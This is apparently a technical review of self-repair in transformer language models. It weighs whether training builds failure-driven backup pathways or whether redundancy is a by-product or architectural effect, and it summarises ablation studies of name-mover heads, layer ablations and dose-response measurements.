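# Whether training produces fault-tolerant circuits in neural networks, and how to test whether redundancy is learned

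## The claim and its rivals

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to compensate partly for the removal of one of its working components. It is best known from large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which compute how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. When researchers switch off a component that was pushing the model towards the right token, the prediction worsens less than the size of that push would suggest, because later stages of the calculation also change.

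It is unclear why a network should have this property. Some training methods deliberately remove parts of the network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and stochastic depth and LayerDrop do the same to whole layers, so a network trained with these methods has had to work with missing parts many times. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a language model trained without any of them. Layers aren't removed from such a model in ordinary use either, so to McGrath and colleagues the redundancy looked like a waste of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) still described the reason for it as an open question.

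One hypothesis is that training builds backup pathways because they protect the network against failures. Rival hypotheses are that the redundancy is a by-product of learning something else, or that it comes from the network's design. Different hypotheses may well be true of different parts of the same network.

### What a removal measures

Almost all large language models are transformers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

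new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text and is the sum of several parallel attention heads. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the answer's logit is a sum of contributions from the separate components, as long as the rescaling factor stays the same.

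Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately: a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space (the space of the network's intermediate values). A circuit is a set of components that together cause a behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John are at a shop, and John hands a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

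To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output and watch what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on a different text. The choice matters because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a constant background. None of these methods changes the weights. The compensation happens within a single pass, as later components respond to the altered stream, so the mechanism that produces it must have been in the weights before the ablation.

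An ablation yields two different measures of importance. The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with all other components held at the values they had in the intact run. The total effect is how far the logit changes when the component goes and everything after it may react. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since a removal ought to harm the later components that depended on the missing output. Often it is smaller, and self-repair is the name for the gap:

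self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a worked example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head reduces that contribution to about zero, so the logit would drop by 0.5 if the rest of the model didn't react. It drops by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can also exceed the original 0.5, in which case the model does better on that token without the head, or be negative, which means that removing the head broke something downstream.

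Removing several components at once makes the effect easier to see. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell from 2.57 logits to 2.29. These three heads are primary components, meaning that they do the job in the intact network. Eight other heads are backup components, meaning that they contribute more once the primary ones are removed. A backup is dormant if it has no effect on the output while the primary component works. Backups need not be dormant, and whether any are has to be measured separately.

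Networks can also compensate for damage other than deletion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of model compression, reports partial compensation in the language model Pythia-410M after a deliberately crude 4-bit rounding of the weights in what it calls retrieval heads. The rounding left these heads active but inaccurate. People run compressed models, so this sort of damage occurs in practice, but it occurs after training, and ordinary training can hardly have prepared the network for it.

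A large self-repair score does not by itself show that a network contains a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy circuits. In each, a component x normally carries a signal u, and the output is x plus the response of a second component. In one circuit, the second component always writes −x, so the output is zero both before and after x is ablated. In the other, the second component writes nothing while x equals u and writes u when x is ablated, so the output is u in both cases. Both circuits have a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero, but only the latter contains a backup in the engineering sense.

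### The hypothesis of protection

The idea that training prepares a network for failure began in this literature as a guess. Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads to check that their circuit was complete, and were surprised to find that other heads took over. They suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to "dysfunctional parts". Presumably they reasoned that when dropout removes a pathway, a network that relies on it alone makes a larger error than a network with a second route. Because training minimises the average error, including the error on runs with missing parts, it would favour the second route.

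McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which shows that self-repair can arise without it. They regard this result as a disproof of this explanation, but dropout may still have added to the redundancy in GPT-2 small, which is a different model.

Instead of dropout, McGrath and colleagues propose "natural dropout" as an explanation. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's weights, each of which should reduce the error on the latest batch of data. If some of these updates accidentally broke a component, the network would encounter failures during training, and robustness to a failing layer would be useful then, even if it is not useful afterwards. They call this a conjecture that needs further research. They also list a competing suggestion, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features'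 directions overlap.

The natural dropout conjecture requires more assumptions than the dropout hypothesis. Dropout's failures are part of the objective that training minimises, whereas natural failures would be accidental side effects of minimising it. For natural dropout to explain backup heads, updates would have to break components often enough and badly enough to matter, and networks with a backup would have to have lower loss when this happened. That advantage would then have to change the weights, which is not obvious, since a pathway with no influence on the output gets little or no gradient. McGrath and colleagues studied a finished model and tested none of these conditions.

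In this report, redundancy is failure-driven if training built or kept it because components failed during training. This is the strong sense in which one might say that a network has learned to be fault-tolerant. The definition includes redundancy that training only kept, since a duplicate pathway might begin as an accident and survive only because the network performed worse without it whenever its partner failed.

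### By-products and architecture

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues suggested the basis for a rival account, by-product redundancy. They thought it unlikely that gradient descent would select perfectly redundant modules, and more likely that modules look redundant when researchers examine only a slice of the training data. Two heads may do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John but quite different things elsewhere. Training could then preserve both because of their different uses, even if neither head ever failed.

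Rushing and Nanda have some evidence that backup heads do useful work even when nothing is ablated. When they ran GPT-2 small on a broader range of text, they could find cases in which the supposed backup heads moved names without any ablation. The backup heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both results fit what Rushing and Nanda call iterative inference. An early component writes a signal into the stream that a task needs doing, and the first capable head does the task and removes the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head with the same ability does the task. The evidence is preliminary, and heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, do not seem to have such backups. The evidence also cannot rule out that a head developed because it did other work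 and that failures during training strengthened it further.

Self-repair can also be a by-product of components that counterbalance each other. GPT-2 small has heads that suppress the correct name, and Wang and colleagues speculate that these limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. When a researcher removes the heads that promote the name, the opposing heads have less to oppose, so they suppress the name less. As in the first toy circuit, the researcher records this as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensation in general is the release of such couplings, which are already active in the intact model.

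Architectural redundancy follows from the network's design, size or initialisation, whatever the data. Normalisation, for example, can produce it. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2 per cent. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21. This is almost exactly the loss in the worked case above, although no component acts as a backup. Rushing and Nanda report that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves deliberately, but grew more cautious when they found this effect. They give a rough estimate that it can offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The effect is not purely architectural,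 since training helps align the outputs of different components.

The other candidate explanation is the residual stream, which lets information bypass any layer. A network with one behaves like a collection of shorter networks that share parts, so losing one layer leaves most routes open. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes this account but also reports a result that limits it. It compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size and position that were unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance, which we would not expect from open routes alone.

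Incidental redundancy consists of by-product and architectural redundancy. By-product redundancy is easily confused with failure-driven redundancy because both are learned. Training made the head that copies names on other texts, and a network with random weights would not have it, but this does not show that training made the head for protection. Similarly, a town's streets let traffic get round a closed bridge, though the builders laid each street to reach the houses on it. Calling the detour a safety measure would require evidence that the town built or kept some street because bridges had closed. The corresponding question for a network is whether the redundancy would still be there if no component had ever failed during training. Comparing trained with untrained networks cannot answer this question, because it separates architecture from learning but does not show what the learning responded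 to.

Evolutionary biologists have the same dispute over genetic robustness, the stability of an organism's traits under mutation. In yeast, up to half of all mutations that disable a gene hardly affect fitness under the growth conditions tested, because other genes compensate. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) sorts the explanations into three classes. Robustness is adaptive if selection favoured it because it buffers mutations, intrinsic if it is a side effect of selection for the trait itself, and congruent if it is a side effect of buffering against environmental changes, such as in temperature. The adaptive class corresponds loosely to failure-driven redundancy and the other two to incidental redundancy. De Visser and colleagues consider a high mutation rate perhaps the most important precondition for the adaptive explanation,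 since the benefit of buffering mutations is usually proportional to how often they occur. Natural dropout depends in the same way on how often updates break components. The biological question remains unsettled. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* (2020) describes the origin of robustness as strongly debated and a combination of causes as more likely than any single one.

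### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results when the conditions of training change. Removing failures while the network still learns the same task equally well is a better test than deliberately adding them. If adding failures increases redundancy, that shows what training can produce under pressure, but ordinary training may exert no such pressure. The table gives each account in its pure form, and a real network may fit a mixture of them.

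| Account | Fewer component failures during training | Training data that gives the backup no other work | Same design with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-driven | Redundancy shrinks | Backup remains as long as failures continue | No specific backups |
| By-product | No change | Backup disappears | No specific backups |
| Architectural | No change | No change | Output already tolerates the loss of a part |

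## What happens when part of a trained language model is removed

### The name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues found the first backup heads while checking their circuit for indirect object identification, the task in the sentences about Mary and John. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time.

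Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence of the same form about three unrelated people, and held all other heads at their original values. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head's output was supporting the right name. Three heads, known as name movers, stood out in this test. They are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. On average, 59 per cent of their attention goes to the correct name. When the researchers simulated each head attending only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

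When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the circuit's output stage, at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names, so that the outputs still reflected the grammar of the sentence but not who was in it. The figures from Gong and colleagues in the previous section give a fall of 11 per cent from a lower starting point, so the exact number depends on the set-up. Using path patching on the damaged model, Wang and colleagues then found that heads with a slight positive effect before the removal had become the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other part of the circuit and had an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

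Only four of the eight heads resemble the name movers in what they attend to and what they write. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to the repeated name. This mixture is easier to explain if the heads developed for various other uses than if training built them as replacements. The evidence is weak, though, because training for robustness would not necessarily produce exact copies of the name movers.

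The eight backups do not fully explain how the model responds to damage. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the full model very differently. They found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and most of these sets had no obvious interpretation. Components outside the 26-head circuit must therefore matter a great deal under some kinds of damage.

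Part of the repair came from the two opposing heads, which suppress the correct name less once the name movers are gone. After the removal, head 10.7 even supported it slightly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They found that the head mainly lowers the score of words that earlier layers predict and that have already occurred in the text. It does this by attending to the earlier occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", for example, early layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". They estimate that this behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers also predict a word that has already occurred, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

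They then calculated each later head's share of the repair by dividing the change in its contribution to the logit difference after the ablation by the total change. The two opposing heads supplied 39 per cent. When a name mover copies a name, the opposing heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens suppression by the opposing heads and strengthens copying by the backup heads, and both changes raise the logit difference. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports a similar mixture in the larger GPT-2 XL, where removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components.

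So more than a third of the repair in the original example came from heads that are useful on ordinary text even when nothing fails, rather than from backups. McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why such heads form. Their candidate explanations include curbing the model's overconfidence and correcting naive copying by early layers, and none involves broken components.

### The Hydra effect

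Wang and colleagues left open whether compensation occurs beyond their special case. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and removed whole layers instead of heads. They tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset, each of which stops just before a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). On each prompt they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

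They measured each layer's direct and total effects. For the direct effect, they passed the layer's output alone through the model's final matrix, with the rescaling factor fixed. For the total effect, they used resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They used 15 other prompts because a single replacement gave very noisy results. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. The two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, so an earlier layer's direct effect was a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

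McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer to see what compensated for the loss. In the examples they show, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the others hardly changed. Removing attention layer 18, for instance, increased the contribution of layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It is unclear whether layer 20 replaces only the lost contribution to the logit or also restores information that other layers would have used. McGrath and colleagues say that separating these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

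The MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many late MLPs lowered the score of the top-ranked token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These MLPs lowered the score less once the attention layer that promoted the token was gone. In the toy circuits from the previous section, erasure means that the second component always cancels x, and repair means that it writes the signal u only when x is missing. Setting x to zero raises the second component's output by u in both circuits, from −u to 0 under erasure and from 0 to u under repair. A measure that records only changes in later components therefore gives the same value for both. Distinguishing them also requires measuring the second component's output before the ablation.

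This matters for the main results, because McGrath and colleagues quantify compensation by adding up changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They computed this for every layer and prompt. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct effect to restore. The very last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. For the layers in between, the compensation closely followed the lost direct effect.

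In this analysis, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effects are strongest. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. This second figure measures how predictable the repair is from one prompt to the next, rather than its size. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the explained variance would be 100 per cent, but the repair would still be small. The slope of the relationship was below one at every layer past layer 13, so on average removing a layer still did harm.

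The kind of compensation also changed with depth. When an early layer was ablated, other attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22 the MLPs' response had become the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The most regular compensation in the study therefore occurred where attention layers did little to replace one another. Attention layers do replace each other in this model, but the 92 per cent figure is mainly evidence of counterbalancing.

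### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is drastic. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and tracked the logit of the actual next token. They ran similar experiments on other Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. Because each head matters on only a small share of tokens, they also reported averages over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

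Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer comes after those heads, so only the final normalisation can compensate for them.

The amount of repair varies widely between heads and tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two of the heads appeared to be repaired on average, but the repair ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's whole direct effect on others, where the model did better without the head. Another head, 20.14, had substantial direct effects, but these showed no clear relation to the loss from removing it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a uniform rule, such as 70 per cent repair for every late head, is false. This is consistent with the 70 per cent repair in the Chinchilla model, which describes whole layers on factual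 prompts, but that figure can't be applied to heads in general.

The repair often restores too much or too little of a removed head's effect, which is only slight evidence against the view that training tuned these responses to replace failed heads. If it had, one might expect the repair to match the lost effect more closely, so the imprecision makes the repair look more like a side effect. But training only has to lower the average error, and a rough backup that helps on most tokens would do that.

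Rushing and Nanda use the term "erasure" only where the later component responds to the earlier one. If the two react in opposite ways to some third component, removing one does not affect the other. Suppose that an early component adds 1.0 to the logit of the correct token, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. Without the early component, the later one contributes zero. The direct effect has fallen by 1.0 but the logit by only 0.3, which gives a self-repair of −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure. The table compares it with a true backup, which contributes nothing in the intact network and adds 0.7 when the early component is missing.

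| | Early component | Later component | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-erasure, intact | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Anti-erasure, early component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, early component removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both pairs have a self-repair of 0.7, but after the removal the first pair keeps none of its contribution and the second keeps 70 per cent.

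Rushing and Nanda examined single neurons in the last MLP layer to see how common anti-erasure is in real models. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which sits just before that layer, and selected the tokens on which the layer compensated most. For each token, they then picked the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation, as anti-erasure requires. Measuring only entire layers would have missed this, because the layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token.

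A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. Each MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. This result needs some caution because Rushing and Nanda chose the top neuron separately for each token after seeing the results, and when thousands of neurons shift in both directions, one will always have shifted furthest. They estimate that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the layer change a little and that these changes largely cancel out. The top neurons also vary from one prompt to another, so they don't form a fixed set that repairs a given head. After the ablation of head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

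### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda propose iterative inference as an explanation for the backup heads. Transformers build up their predictions gradually, and converting the residual stream into token scores halfway through the model often gives a rough version of the final answer. The hypothesis is that many components improve the current guess directly instead of preparing intermediate results for a long chain of later steps. Several heads in different layers may then be able to make the same improvement. A later head would make it only if the earlier ones had not, so the model would self-repair without any mechanism for detecting damage.

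The backup name movers start to move names when they receive the name movers' usual input. This suggests that both groups of heads respond to something already in the stream at that point, but it does not show that the name movers normally remove that signal. Rushing and Nanda point out that giving a later head the earlier stream is the same as zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, so the experiment removes more than the name movers.

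Rushing and Nanda tested for such a signal more directly. They added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. In GPT-2 Medium, this reduced the direct effect of head 21.1, and adding three or five times the output reduced it further. They call such heads self-repressing. These heads behave as the hypothesis requires, since their output seems to signal that the job is done. The backup name movers fit this pattern too, because they attend less to a name once a name mover has copied it.

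But Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grows when they receive their own output, and heads that combine both tendencies. The hypothesis doesn't predict either kind. McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads respond to how strongly the stream already favours the correct name, as they should if later heads respond to the current guess. They removed the direction that corresponds to the correct name's logit from what the name movers pass on to later heads, and most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in the name movers' output must hold the backup heads back, and its meaning is unknown.

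Some heads seem to have no backups, which is further evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda mention previous-token and induction heads, though only anecdotally, and the heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These last heads depend on the results of earlier ones, and it is hard to see how a circuit with several dependent steps could be repeated across many layers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others are too complex or demanding for several heads to do. This may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Without an independent way to tell which jobs are too basic or too complex, one can explain away almost any job without a backup.

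Iterative inference, if correct, explains why a capable head takes over after another is deleted, but not why the network has more than one capable head. The by-product account offers a natural explanation, but a network whose parts often failed during training could also have several capable heads and respond to a deletion in the same way.

### Why deletion cannot identify the cause

Compensation is now well established. Researchers have found it in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Chinchilla models, after removing single attention heads and whole layers, on both artificial sentences and ordinary text. The evidence is causal because the runs with and without the removal use the same text and weights, so the removal must have caused any change in the later layers.

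Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put the network into an internal state that no input could produce. Ordinary training never shaped the network's behaviour in such a state, so its response to the ablation may be accidental rather than learned. The warning has less force if components really failed during training, whether through dropout or through damaging updates, because training would then have shaped how the network behaves with parts missing. Whether an ablated network is in an unfamiliar state therefore depends on its training history, which the competing accounts disagree about.

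A deletion experiment compares a trained network with a damaged version of itself. The result depends on the weights and the text, and the weights don't show why training produced them. The failure-driven and by-product accounts both predict that an ordinary trained model will compensate for a removed head, and the architectural account predicts that its output will change little. Repeating the experiment on more models of the same kind therefore cannot decide between the three accounts. Deletion can still help test them in a study that varies the training, by measuring how much performance two networks lose when only one was trained with failures.

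Even in a trained network, a single deletion doesn't establish how the remaining components respond to damage. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup name movers are hard to identify by ordinary ablations but easy to identify once the name movers are removed, as one would expect of components that become active only when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues object that a deletion tests only one level of damage, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that responds in proportion to the damage.

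## Whether backup pathways are dormant before the failure

The word "backup" suggests a component that does nothing until another one fails. This combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that the component is dormant, with no effect on the intact model's output. The other is that it responds like a switch, staying at its resting level until the damage passes some threshold. A dormant component could instead respond to even the slightest damage.

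The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Each row shows how much a later component adds to the answer's logit as the primary component's signal weakens.

| Type of component | Signal intact | Half the signal left | No signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant switch | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dormant, responds in proportion | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Active, responds in proportion | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

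A complete deletion gives the same final value in all three cases. Two 2026 studies went beyond this test. Gong and colleagues compared each component's importance before and after a failure, and Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the failure.

### Components that matter more after a failure

The method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, starts from a known set S of primary components and looks for other components that become more important when S is missing. For each candidate u, it measures how far the logits move when u is ablated in the intact model, and how much further they move when u is ablated after S. The score is the difference:

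score(u) = E(effect of removing u without S) − E(effect of removing u with S present)

A component that matters equally in both conditions therefore scores zero, however important it is. E is the size of a change v in the logits, averaged over prompts:

E(v) = average of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. A shift common to all the logits would not change the probabilities, and subtracting v̄ removes it.

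The comparison is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they are missing. A backup has activation b, an irrelevant component has activation n, and both activations are normally 1. The output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) b] w

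where w is the change in the logits that the primary components normally produce. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Removing the backup then changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same holds for n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. Any measure built from a single component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give both components the same value. With q = 0, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies all of w and removing it erases w. Its score is E(w), while the irrelevant component still scores zero.

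The proof shows that such backups are possible, but not that training produces them. To test the method on a real model, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by their score. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. Their score reached an AUC of 0.941 for the eight known backup name movers. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665, and ranking heads by importance after the removal, without the subtraction, reached 0.758. The top of the list is less impressive than the AUC suggests, since only four of the first eight heads are known backups.

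This risks circularity because researchers originally identified these backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads were known backups, and the AUC for this set was 0.983.

The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the harm done by removing them, and how far the output moved. When they used these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40 on new prompts. A general reaction to damage would not be so selective. But this selectivity fits both main accounts of how backups arise, since heads that copy names for other purposes would also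 respond specifically to missing name movers.

To test whether the backups' response causes the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. Freezing them lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.57 logits. Removing the name movers alone had lowered it by only 0.28, so the damage would have been about three times as large without the backups' response. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered the lead by 0.90 logits, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

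Outside the name-mover example, the method's scores are a weak guide to which heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues ran twelve further tests, covering four kinds of head, and compared the scores with the repair measured by freezing individual heads. The two measures agreed in direction in eleven of the tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### How quiet the known backups are

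The backup heads already contribute in the intact model, according to measurements by Gong and colleagues, who call these heads dormant. Together, the eight backups add 0.57 logits to the correct name's lead, compared with 2.52 from the three name movers. After the removal, the backups add 1.68 logits, roughly three times as much as before.

The direct effect of head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues present as a concrete example of a dormant backup, rises from 0.07 to 0.21. Later heads could in principle cancel direct effects, but the total effects are not zero either. Ablating a backup causes an average drop of 0.05 logits in the intact model and 0.10 logits after the name movers have been ablated. Individual backups may still be close to dormant, and a head that is nearly inactive on these sentences may be active on other text.

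Heads other than the backups also change. Together, the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor known backups went from lowering the correct name's lead by 0.77 logits to raising it by 0.39. This shift of 1.17 is slightly larger than the 1.11 from the eight backups. An account that includes only the three name movers and eight backups therefore leaves out about half of the change in the heads' direct contributions.

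The backups can also be found without causing a failure. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, which gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers only the activation, gradient and ablation effect of a single component. The first measure compares components with each other, and the second uses knowledge of what name movers attend to.

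### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues studied how compensation changes when the primary signal weakens gradually. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core and set their activation to

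activation = m − (λ/2) Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 3, 2 and 1. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2, outside the range between the two natural values. If the activations were 3 and 2 instead, zero ablation would be a dose of −5. Zero ablation can therefore push the signal well past reversal, and by a different amount for each pair of statements. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose that the experimenter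 did not choose.

At each dose they measured the contribution E of later neurons and other single directions. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how much of the model's margin between the two verdicts this removed. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their proposed law is

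E = own + gain × λ

The term "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information. The gain is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A direction with a negative gain is a counterweight, because its contribution moves against the core, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

One neuron in the Gemma model shows how a constant gain can resemble a backup switching on. On true statements, its fitted line is roughly E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.33 at the neutral dose (λ = 0) and +0.40 when the core is fully reversed (λ = −1). In a deletion study that compared only the end points, the neuron would appear to switch from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, even though the slope of its fitted response to the core is the same throughout.

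Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio doesn't apply to the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

The couplings are also reflected in the weights. Gains tended to be larger where the later component's input weights were more sensitive to the direction of the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The models' base versions, which had no instruction tuning, responded in the same way, so the couplings came from the original training on text or from the initial weights.

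### A switch or a line

A threshold in the dose response would suggest a switch, and a straight line would suggest a coupling that is always on. The 68 directions had to show a reliable slope, but a response with a threshold can also have one. A better test is to predict the response at the neutral dose from the responses at the four other doses between −1 and 1. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's measured range. For a component that stayed flat until the neutral dose and then rose steadily, the error would be more than a third of its total rise. Most of these directions therefore do not behave like this kind of switch.

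They don't follow an exact straight line either. A curve predicted the half-dose results with about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error, although the curvature was small and hardly changed the estimated gains. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is linear. The response levels off beyond full reversal, so they claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

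The law's limited range matters for the hypothesis that training prepares networks for failure. Dropout, for example, sets activations to zero, which can be well outside their natural range. Mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average, can also fall outside the range. When Ahmad and colleagues placed mean ablation of one name mover, head 9.6, on the dose scale, 40 per cent of the prompt pairs fell outside the range in which the law holds. The law is therefore best supported for mild disturbances, and a component that fails completely may cause a larger one.

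The four large models all performed the same task, with the answer read at a single token. To check the method on a different task, Ahmad and colleagues used it on the name movers of GPT-2 small. They gradually moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards the outputs these heads produce when the names in the sentence are exchanged. This change can affect ten heads of the known circuit, which lie in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative gains.

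Only four of the eight known backups followed the line, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. Two others are in the same layer as the altered name movers and cannot respond to them. The remaining two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response. For the original example, the evidence that backups are always-on couplings therefore comes only from those four heads.

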